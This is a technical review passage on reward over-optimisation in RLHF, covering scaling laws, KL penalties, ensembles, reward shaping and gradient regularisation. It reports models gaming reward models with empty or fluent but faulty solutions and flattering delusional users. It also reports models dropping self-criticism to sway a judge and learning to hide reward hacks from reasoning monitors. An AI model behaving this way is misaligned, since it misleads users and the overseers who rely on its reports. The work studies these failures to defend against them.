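Tracking true reward throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

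They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy, they used the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

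$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and the initial policy has a gold score of zero. The $\alpha$ term describes the early improvement and the $\beta$ term the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

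Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

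PPO reached a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which developers had been using to prevent over-optimisation. The penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. It also allowed a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warned that their results with the penalty might be sensitive to their training settings.

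The gold model is itself a reward model, so these experiments can't detect mistakes that people make when they judge answers. A proxy may also share more errors with another reward model than with people.

### What later experiments confirm and add

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall with open models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained Pythia models and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern with OPT models. Direct preference optimisation and similar methods over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold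 score. Over-optimisation tends to shrink when developers retrain the reward model over several rounds, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in true reward in a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

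$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ term matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain rises roughly with the square root of the divergence. The $M$ term arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. The policy can at best choose the best relevant answer among these, and the expected maximum of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number.

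Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The theory suggests that the allowed divergence should grow with $\log M$. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. PPO needs much more divergence for the same gain, so the recommended divergence may not carry over to policy gradients.

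### The optimum under a KL penalty

From here on, $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. For one prompt, the usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Direct preference optimisation starts from the policy that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that no other policy does better, we first rearrange this as $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

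$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit one time in a million, and the reward model scores it 10 points above all other answers, which all have equal scores. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{10/\beta}$.

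| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of the exploit at the optimum | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.72 | 52% | 6.5 nats |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

Exploits are occasional when $\beta$ is 1, but halving it to 0.5 makes nearly every answer an exploit. Doubling all the reward model's scores would have the same effect, so a value of $\beta$ that is safe with one reward model may not be safe with another. The penalty is also the same for an exploit as for an excellent answer that is equally rare and has the same lead in score. A real run may end long before it reaches the optimum, because rare exploits gain probability slowly at first.

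### A Bayesian reading of the penalty

Gao and colleagues cite Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), who view training with a KL penalty as a form of Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence about each completion, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, because it minimises the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior.

On this view, the penalty is useful even if the reward model is perfect. Without it, the policy would eventually produce only the highest-scoring completions and lose the variety of the original language model. In practice, a policy can also become repetitive when variety would not lower its reward. A model given a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" learned to repeat the word as often as possible, although one mention earned the full reward.

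In an online discussion of the idea, some researchers replied that a policy should usually give the best answer, and that developers who want variety should reward it directly. One of them saw the penalty more as a stopgap that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Others answered that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. Staying close to existing text would then be important protection against bad feedback.

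The argument about keeping up applies only if someone updates the reward model. With a frozen one, slowing the policy only delays over-optimisation, so the penalty has to work by limiting how far the policy eventually moves. The Bayesian reading doesn't solve the problem of wrong rewards. With $\beta = 0.5$, the correct posterior in the example assigns the exploit a probability of 99.8%.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

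Resetting the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals during training is a useful test of how much of the training outcome the optimum explains. If training reached the optimum in every round, each round would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so two rounds with $\beta = 1$ would give the same result as one with $\beta = 0.5$. Resets would then be no better than a weaker penalty.

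Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold model to judge the summaries. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty, and no fixed value of $\beta$ matched the resets. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, though, resets made no difference. The Pythia result suggests that the outcome can depend on the course of training as well as on the optimum of the objective.

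The quantity that the penalty measures also matters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and does not depend on the reference policy. Training with the KL penalty remained stable, while the entropy bonus led to severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached similar KL divergences without immediately collapsing, so a divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

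A strong KL penalty can prevent over-optimisation but may also prevent much of the improvement. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments, avoiding over-optimisation of a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A heavy tail means that the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential.

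For example, suppose the probability of a score above $t$ under the reference policy is $1/t^3$. A policy could copy the reference policy almost exactly but give a total probability of one in 100,000 to completions that score above a million. This raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.0003 nats. If scores instead had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

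If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy gets a much higher proxy reward while its answers are no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normally distributed. They also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring sequence was only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. Using it for 1% of answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible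 texts, so larger errors might still exist.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, but real errors probably aren't independent of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds an unbiased error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The expected quality of an answer is 0.87 if it scores 2, but only 0.45 if it scores 3 and 0.29 if it scores 4. It falls because most of the highest-scoring answers are mediocre ones with large errors, even though neither quality nor error has a heavy tail.

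### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an exploit. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score a normal answer 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3, and an exploit 9, 1, 2, 1 and 2. The exploit has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.6, but its lowest score is 1, compared with 2 for the normal answer. Subtracting half the variance from each average gives 2.48 for the normal answer and −1.6 for the exploit.

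With best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score across the reward models or subtracting the variance prevented over-optimisation. With PPO, these methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. This penalty did not noticeably lower the gold score, and a single reward model needed one twenty times larger. In the *Scalable Ensembling* experiments, three scalar heads on one shared network worked about as well as three separate models.

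An ensemble of reward models can't detect an error that all its members share, and models with the same training data probably share many. In an experiment on the AlpacaFarm dataset, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that PPO still over-optimised when it used the ensemble's lowest score as the reward. A method that discourages text unlike the reward model's training data kept improving both the proxy and gold rewards.

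### Limiting the reward

Reward shaping changes the score before the policy trains on it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer from the reference policy to the same prompt and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer is better than the reference answer. An answer that leads by 3 points gets 0.953, while an exploit that leads by 10 gets 0.99995. The exploit's advantage over the good answer shrinks from 7 points to less than 0.05. A reward between 0 and 1 also can't have heavy tails.

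Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared its answers with those of the model before PPO, adjusting for length. The trained model won 0.1% of the time with the ordinary reward and 70.8% with the shaped reward. Rescaling rewards using the lowest and highest scores so far gave a win rate of 67.0%, and averaging the weights of several reward models gave 60.7%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average failed completely, perhaps because the limit rises along with the scores.

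The weak KL penalty may partly explain why the ordinary reward did unusually badly here. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the answers. Shaping helped less with GRPO, which has no value network. This supports the researchers' explanation that very large rewards make PPO's value network unreliable. Limiting the reward can be harmful when extreme values are real. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a limited reward would ignore the difference between large and enormous losses.

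### Early stopping and gradient regularisation

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the true reward declines. The proxy reward may keep rising past that point, so developers need a separate measure of quality. Fu and colleagues found that the timing was less critical with a shaped reward, because answers stayed good for longer and the point where the training reward levelled off was a reasonable time to stop.

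Ackermann and colleagues tested whether other measures still help when every run uses early stopping. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the results. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat the reference answers in the dataset.

| Qwen2.5 policy | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | With KL penalty | With reference resets | With gradient regularisation |
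|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty improved on early stopping at all three sizes, which is evidence against treating the two as equivalent in general.

Gradient regularisation did best. It subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the policy gradient from the objective:

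$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The gradient penalty is based on the idea that exploits are often sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy loses a lot of the score. It steers training towards flatter regions. The software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again for the same completions. It then uses the difference between the two to make the gradient smaller. In one set-up, this raised the policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the completions took 7.4 seconds.

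Regularisation also helped when the judge was a language model. On school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy. Training it against a judge of the same size reduced accuracy to 1.9% without regularisation, but raised it to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous outputs and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly holds for text. The method also doesn't protect against exploits that earn a high score over a broad, flat region, which might include a habit that earns a high score in almost any wording.

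### Restricting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report a case where gradient regularisation only delayed reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompts, and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

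Their alternative, directional projection, first trains the model briefly on clean examples and finds the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. The rank is the number of directions it keeps. The table also includes sharpness-aware minimisation, another method that favours flat regions.

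| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Directional projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Directional projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Directional projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

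Ordinary training also included a weak KL penalty of 0.001, which didn't prevent the collapse. Directional projection performed much better, but this is a preliminary study of one model and one loophole, and its reward didn't come from a learned reward model. The method needs clean examples that already point the model in the right direction. If a skill requires changes that those examples don't produce, the projection could block it along with the exploit.

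## Which reward model errors different optimisers find

KL penalties, ensembles and limits on the reward reduce how much a policy can gain from a reward model's errors. Which errors an optimiser finds may depend on how it searches. One hypothesis is that an optimiser with access to the reward model's gradient can find high-scoring nonsense strings that no policy would write. A policy gradient can only reinforce text that the policy has sampled, so the text it finds should be fluent. If this is right, training without the reward model's gradient might avoid exploiting some of the reward model's worst errors.

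### Searching text and training a policy

Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to a string of 100 unrelated tokens, and the policy gives each of those tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000. The policy then writes the string with probability $10^{-300}$. One pass through the questions in *DeepSeekMath*, with 64 completions each, produces about nine million completions, so that run would almost certainly not include the string. But a ten-token compliment whose tokens each have a probability of one half appears about once in 1,000 completions. Shang and colleagues' theorem on improbable errors likewise implies that errors on strings as unlikely as the first do little harm early in training.

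A gradient search over text doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities. It can give every token in the vocabulary an adjustable weight at each position, then use the reward model's gradient to change all the weights at once.

Backpropagating the reward into a policy falls between the two. With a Gumbel-softmax, the direct effect of a token's logit $\ell_i$ on the reward at one position is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \ell_i} = \frac{\tilde y_i}{\tau}\Big(s_i - \sum_j \tilde y_j s_j\Big)$$

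where $\tilde y_i$ is the token's weight in the blend, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $s_i$ is the dot product of the token's embedding with the reward's gradient. The weight $\tilde y_i$ plays much the same part as the completion's probability in a policy gradient, so a token that the policy considers very unlikely usually gets a very small push. But every token in the vocabulary gets some push at every position, even if the policy didn't sample it. A policy trained this way might therefore reach some exploits that a policy gradient would miss, but probably not as easily as a direct search over text.

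### Gradient search on three reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried both a gradient search over text and a policy gradient on three process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Two of them, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the score for the whole solution. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to find the first wrong step, so a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step.

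The gradient search used eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. It looked for a single sequence of tokens that would raise the average score when added to all eight. A Gumbel-softmax allowed each position in the sequence to be a blend of tokens during the search, and a penalty gradually turned each blend into a single real token. The same sequence was then added to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, which the search hadn't used.

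| Reward model | Problems | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 2024 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| | 2025 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 2024 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| | 2025 | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 2024 | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| | 2025 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The smallest model gave flawed solutions a nearly perfect score when 100 tokens were added. The same sequence worked almost as well on the 2025 problems, so it exploited a general weakness rather than a peculiarity of the eight solutions. The sequences were less strange than the hypothesis would suggest, consisting mostly of formatting tokens and the connecting words that mathematicians use between steps.

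The researchers also optimised a single embedding that didn't have to match any token. It raised the small model's average score substantially, while the best real token they found raised it by only 0.05. Some of the errors a gradient search finds therefore have no equivalent in text, so a policy that outputs tokens can't exploit them.

The search barely affected the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and lowered Qwen's score on the 2024 problems. Kwa and colleagues' search for high-scoring token sequences also found little in a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist this kind of attack better.

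However, the search may have been weak. Adding one optimised token to the 2024 solutions lowered Qwen's average score from 0.658 to 0.355, so the search did much worse than leaving the solutions alone. With Skywork 7B, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, although a longer sequence gives the search more options. These results show that one method failed on eight solutions, but a better search might have found a high-scoring sequence.

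Qwen's scoring rule also made the search harder, because a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the solution scores 0.10. Improving either of the first two steps doesn't change that score, so only the third provides a gradient. Tiwari and colleagues think that raising one step's score may also have lowered the scores of others. The search could only insert tokens before the solution, so the wrong steps remained in the text that the reward model scored.

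They also measured how well the high scores survived small changes to the added tokens. With 100 added tokens on Skywork 1.5B, the high-scoring region was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. This is a concern for defences such as gradient regularisation, which assume that exploits are sharp peaks. However, those defences measure sharpness in the policy's parameters, while this test measured it in the text. The size of the region also doesn't show how exploitable a model is, since it was largest for Qwen, where the search had failed.

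### The same reward models under GRPO

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. They did this with Skywork 1.5B and Qwen 7B as the reward model, but not with Skywork 7B.

With Qwen 7B, which had resisted the gradient search, the policy's score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same single sentence, a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no wrong step, and the reward model gave it the maximum score.

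This exploit is easy for a policy gradient to reach. Language models often begin a solution with a sentence like this, so the policy mainly had to learn to stop after it. Shorter solutions may also have received higher rewards. For example, if the reward model flags each step as wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the probability that no step is flagged is 0.11 for a ten-step solution and 0.51 for a three-step solution. The policy could then increase its reward gradually by writing less. Tiwari and colleagues don't describe the intermediate stages, so this is only a plausible explanation.

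The gradient search could not have found the empty sentence, because it wasn't allowed to delete the flawed solution. The two tests therefore differ both in what they could change and in whether they used the gradient. A cleaner comparison would let the gradient search write the entire answer.

With Skywork 1.5B, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that sounded like mathematics but were wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing their mathematical content.

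| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score from Skywork 1.5B |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after GRPO | 0.641 |
| Policy after GRPO, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to content. That content can't be mostly correct reasoning, because the policy still failed on nearly all the problems it trained on. It could include fluent but invalid arguments that still score well after rephrasing.

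The Qwen result shows that a reward model can resist one gradient search and still fail completely under a policy gradient. Withholding the reward model's gradient from the optimiser doesn't prevent this, because some of the model's errors are in ordinary text that the policy already writes or nearly writes. The tests don't show which kind of optimiser is more dangerous in general, because they involved only two GRPO runs and the settings for the gradient search list a single random seed.

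The choice of problems also made reward hacking more likely. AIME problems are very hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the policy almost never sampled a correct solution that training could reinforce. Nearly all the differences in score within a group of completions must have come from something other than correctness. A policy that could already solve a third of the problems might have improved for a while before exploiting the reward model.

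### What simple edits reveal

Before these tests, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o edit existing solutions, or the questions they answered, and measured how the scores changed. The first four edits in the table leave the reasoning intact, so they should not change a good reward model's score. The rest make the solution wrong, irrelevant or impossible to check, so they should lower the score sharply.

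| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

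Some of these numbers point to the exploits that GRPO found. Removing the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07, so this reward model can rate a text highly without the question, and the policy's empty sentence would fit any question. A false assumption lowered Skywork 7B's score by only 0.15, and the policy trained on the smaller Skywork model learned to write impressive but faulty reasoning.

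The results for swapped questions are less clear. The paper says Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen largely misses it, but Qwen's average score falls further than Skywork's.

Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed Skywork 7B's score by only 0.02, but rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered Skywork 1.5B's score by 0.17. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size, but it suggests that a reward model whose scores seem unaffected by style on ordinary text can still give higher scores to particular styles that a policy learns in training. Developers who test a reward model only on existing answers could miss this weakness.

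### Exploits in fluent text

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits. The most common kind uses superficial features such as length, flattery, politeness and formatting. Other policies fabricate reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer, or write text that influences the judge or conceals errors from it. All of these can consist entirely of fluent prose, but agents with tools can also change the tests or logs that determine their reward.

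The most familiar exploit involves answer length, but whether answers get longer or shorter depends on the reward model. Tiwari and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, and neither scored solutions higher for being wordier. Instead, training with GRPO against Qwen's scoring rule led to the shortest answer that still looked like the start of a solution. A penalty on long answers, which many developers would try first, wouldn't have prevented this.

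The 43% of Skywork's reward gain that disappeared after rephrasing may reflect formatting as well as wording, since the rewritten solutions could differ in both. Formatting tokens also appeared in the sequences that the gradient search found for the same reward model. Both optimisers may therefore have exploited a similar tendency to reward text that looks like mathematics, the gradient search with an unnatural string and policy gradients with readable prose.

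In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built a test for flattery. A simulated user asked whether a delusional idea was true, for example whether new streetlights were there to watch them. The message also included summaries of past conversations, which revealed whether the user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it. For sceptical users, the reward followed sensible criteria. For trusting users, it went to answers that agreed with the delusion, much as a real user might rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with them.

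They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on this reward with reinforcement learning. At every checkpoint they analysed, the model endorsed the delusions of at least 20% of trusting users. An evaluation with only sceptical users would miss this, and an average over both groups would understate it because trusting users made up only half of the examples.

A second test concerned text that could influence the judge. The model had to link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. The judge, a language model, read the whole response and decided whether the links were valid. Honest self-criticism could persuade the judge to reject a link, so the model could gain reward by omitting the criticism or insisting that every link was valid.

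This exploit requires no unusual wording, because the policy gains reward by leaving out something true. The researchers suggest removing the commentary before the judge sees the answer. To measure the true reward, they removed the commentary for one judge and used a second judge to check that the response still contained real self-criticism.

### When the penalty reads the reasoning

A policy gradient trains a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. If part of the reward depends on the content of the reasoning, training changes the reasoning even if the behaviour it describes stays the same.

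Suppose a policy tries to solve a task properly half the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it in its reasoning 40% of the time, and takes the same shortcut without mentioning it 10% of the time. The proper attempts earn an average reward of 0.3 because some fail, while shortcuts earn 1. Developers add a penalty of 0.8 for shortcuts, but it applies only when the reasoning mentions one.

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward after the penalty | Push on the logit |
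|---|---|---|---|
| Proper solution | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.015 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.052 |
| Shortcut, silent | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.067 |

The push on each behaviour is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.33. Open shortcuts become less common, and at first about 73% of the probability they lose goes to silent shortcuts and 27% to proper solutions. As training continues, silent shortcuts take over because they have the highest reward. If the penalty applied to both kinds of shortcut, proper solutions would have the highest reward.

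Something like this happened in a small training run at Google that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model. Google described it in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to the safety of a new model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

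During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking-related terms therefore greatly exaggerates the drop in openly discussed hacks. This estimate is rough because the features and the hacks aren't the same measure.

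Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Silent hacks already made up 11.2% of the total at the start, so the policy gradient had plenty of them to reinforce.

The change also makes monitoring less effective. A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have caught 88.8% of all hacks at the start of the run but only 63.6% at the end.

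### Optimising the prompt instead of the weights

Biddulph and Carroll looked for exploits by optimising the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, instead of its weights. Any strategy that raises the reward then has to work through the prompt's text, which people can read.

They used GEPA, an existing method that works with two language models. One performs the tasks under a given prompt, and the other reads the responses and rewards and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision earns a higher average reward on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a separate set and adds it to a pool of candidates. It then picks the next prompt to revise from the candidates that did best on at least one task. Like a policy gradient, GEPA needs the reward model's scores but not its gradient.

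Qwen3-30B-A3B performed the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each proposed the prompts in separate runs. Besides the flattery and word-chain tests, the tasks included multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint towards a wrong answer. On those with a hint, the reward went to the hinted answer.

The researchers then compared the optimised prompts with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. Among models that hacked often, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the reasoning did, and usually in detail, while the reasoning tended to mention it only in passing. In the flattery test, the reasoning rarely explained why the model agreed with some users and corrected others, but the prompts stated the difference explicitly.

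A language model decided whether a text described the exploit. Its labels and those of the judges that detected hacking matched two human annotators' labels 88% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

Readable exploits are also easier to remove. The researchers had a language model delete the instructions that described the hack and keep the rest of the prompt. This lowered the reward used in training, but it reduced hacking and raised the true reward. The editing model was told which hack to look for, which a developer would learn by reading the prompt. Removing an exploit from a policy's weights usually takes further training, and it's harder to tell whether any of it remains.

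The comparison calls for some caution because most of the runs explicitly asked the second model to look for reward hacks, which the models otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest. Without this request, prompts still appeared easier to monitor than reasoning. All three tests also used exploits simple enough to carry out without reasoning, so the model had little need to write them down. For complicated exploits in coding tasks, the researchers expect prompts to be about as readable as reasoning, but not necessarily more so.

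Prompt optimisation often earned less reward than reinforcement learning, which suggests that it could miss exploits that a trained policy would find. In two of the three tests, no prompt fully matched the trained models. However, reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model to reach its final reward.

Showing the prompt-writing model some answers from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, along with their rewards, improved its prompts in at least one of the tests. Adding the policy's reasoning never significantly raised the reward, so the answers and rewards seem to have contained most of the useful information. A developer could use this method to turn what a policy has learned into instructions that people can read.

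An optimised prompt may not mention a bad habit the model already has. In an earlier version of the word-chain test, the model seldom criticised its own answers whatever the prompt contained, so there was no pressure to add an instruction against self-criticism. A few prompts also encouraged hacking without describing it. Gradient-based searches can produce prompts that work but that nobody can understand, so readability depends on having a language model write the revisions.

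## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Developers can also respond to an exploit by correcting the reward model. Training then becomes a loop in which the current policy generates completions, an outside source labels them or supplies reference texts for comparison, the reward model trains on the new data, and the policy continues training against the updated scores. A reward model updated this way is called a co-trained reward model.

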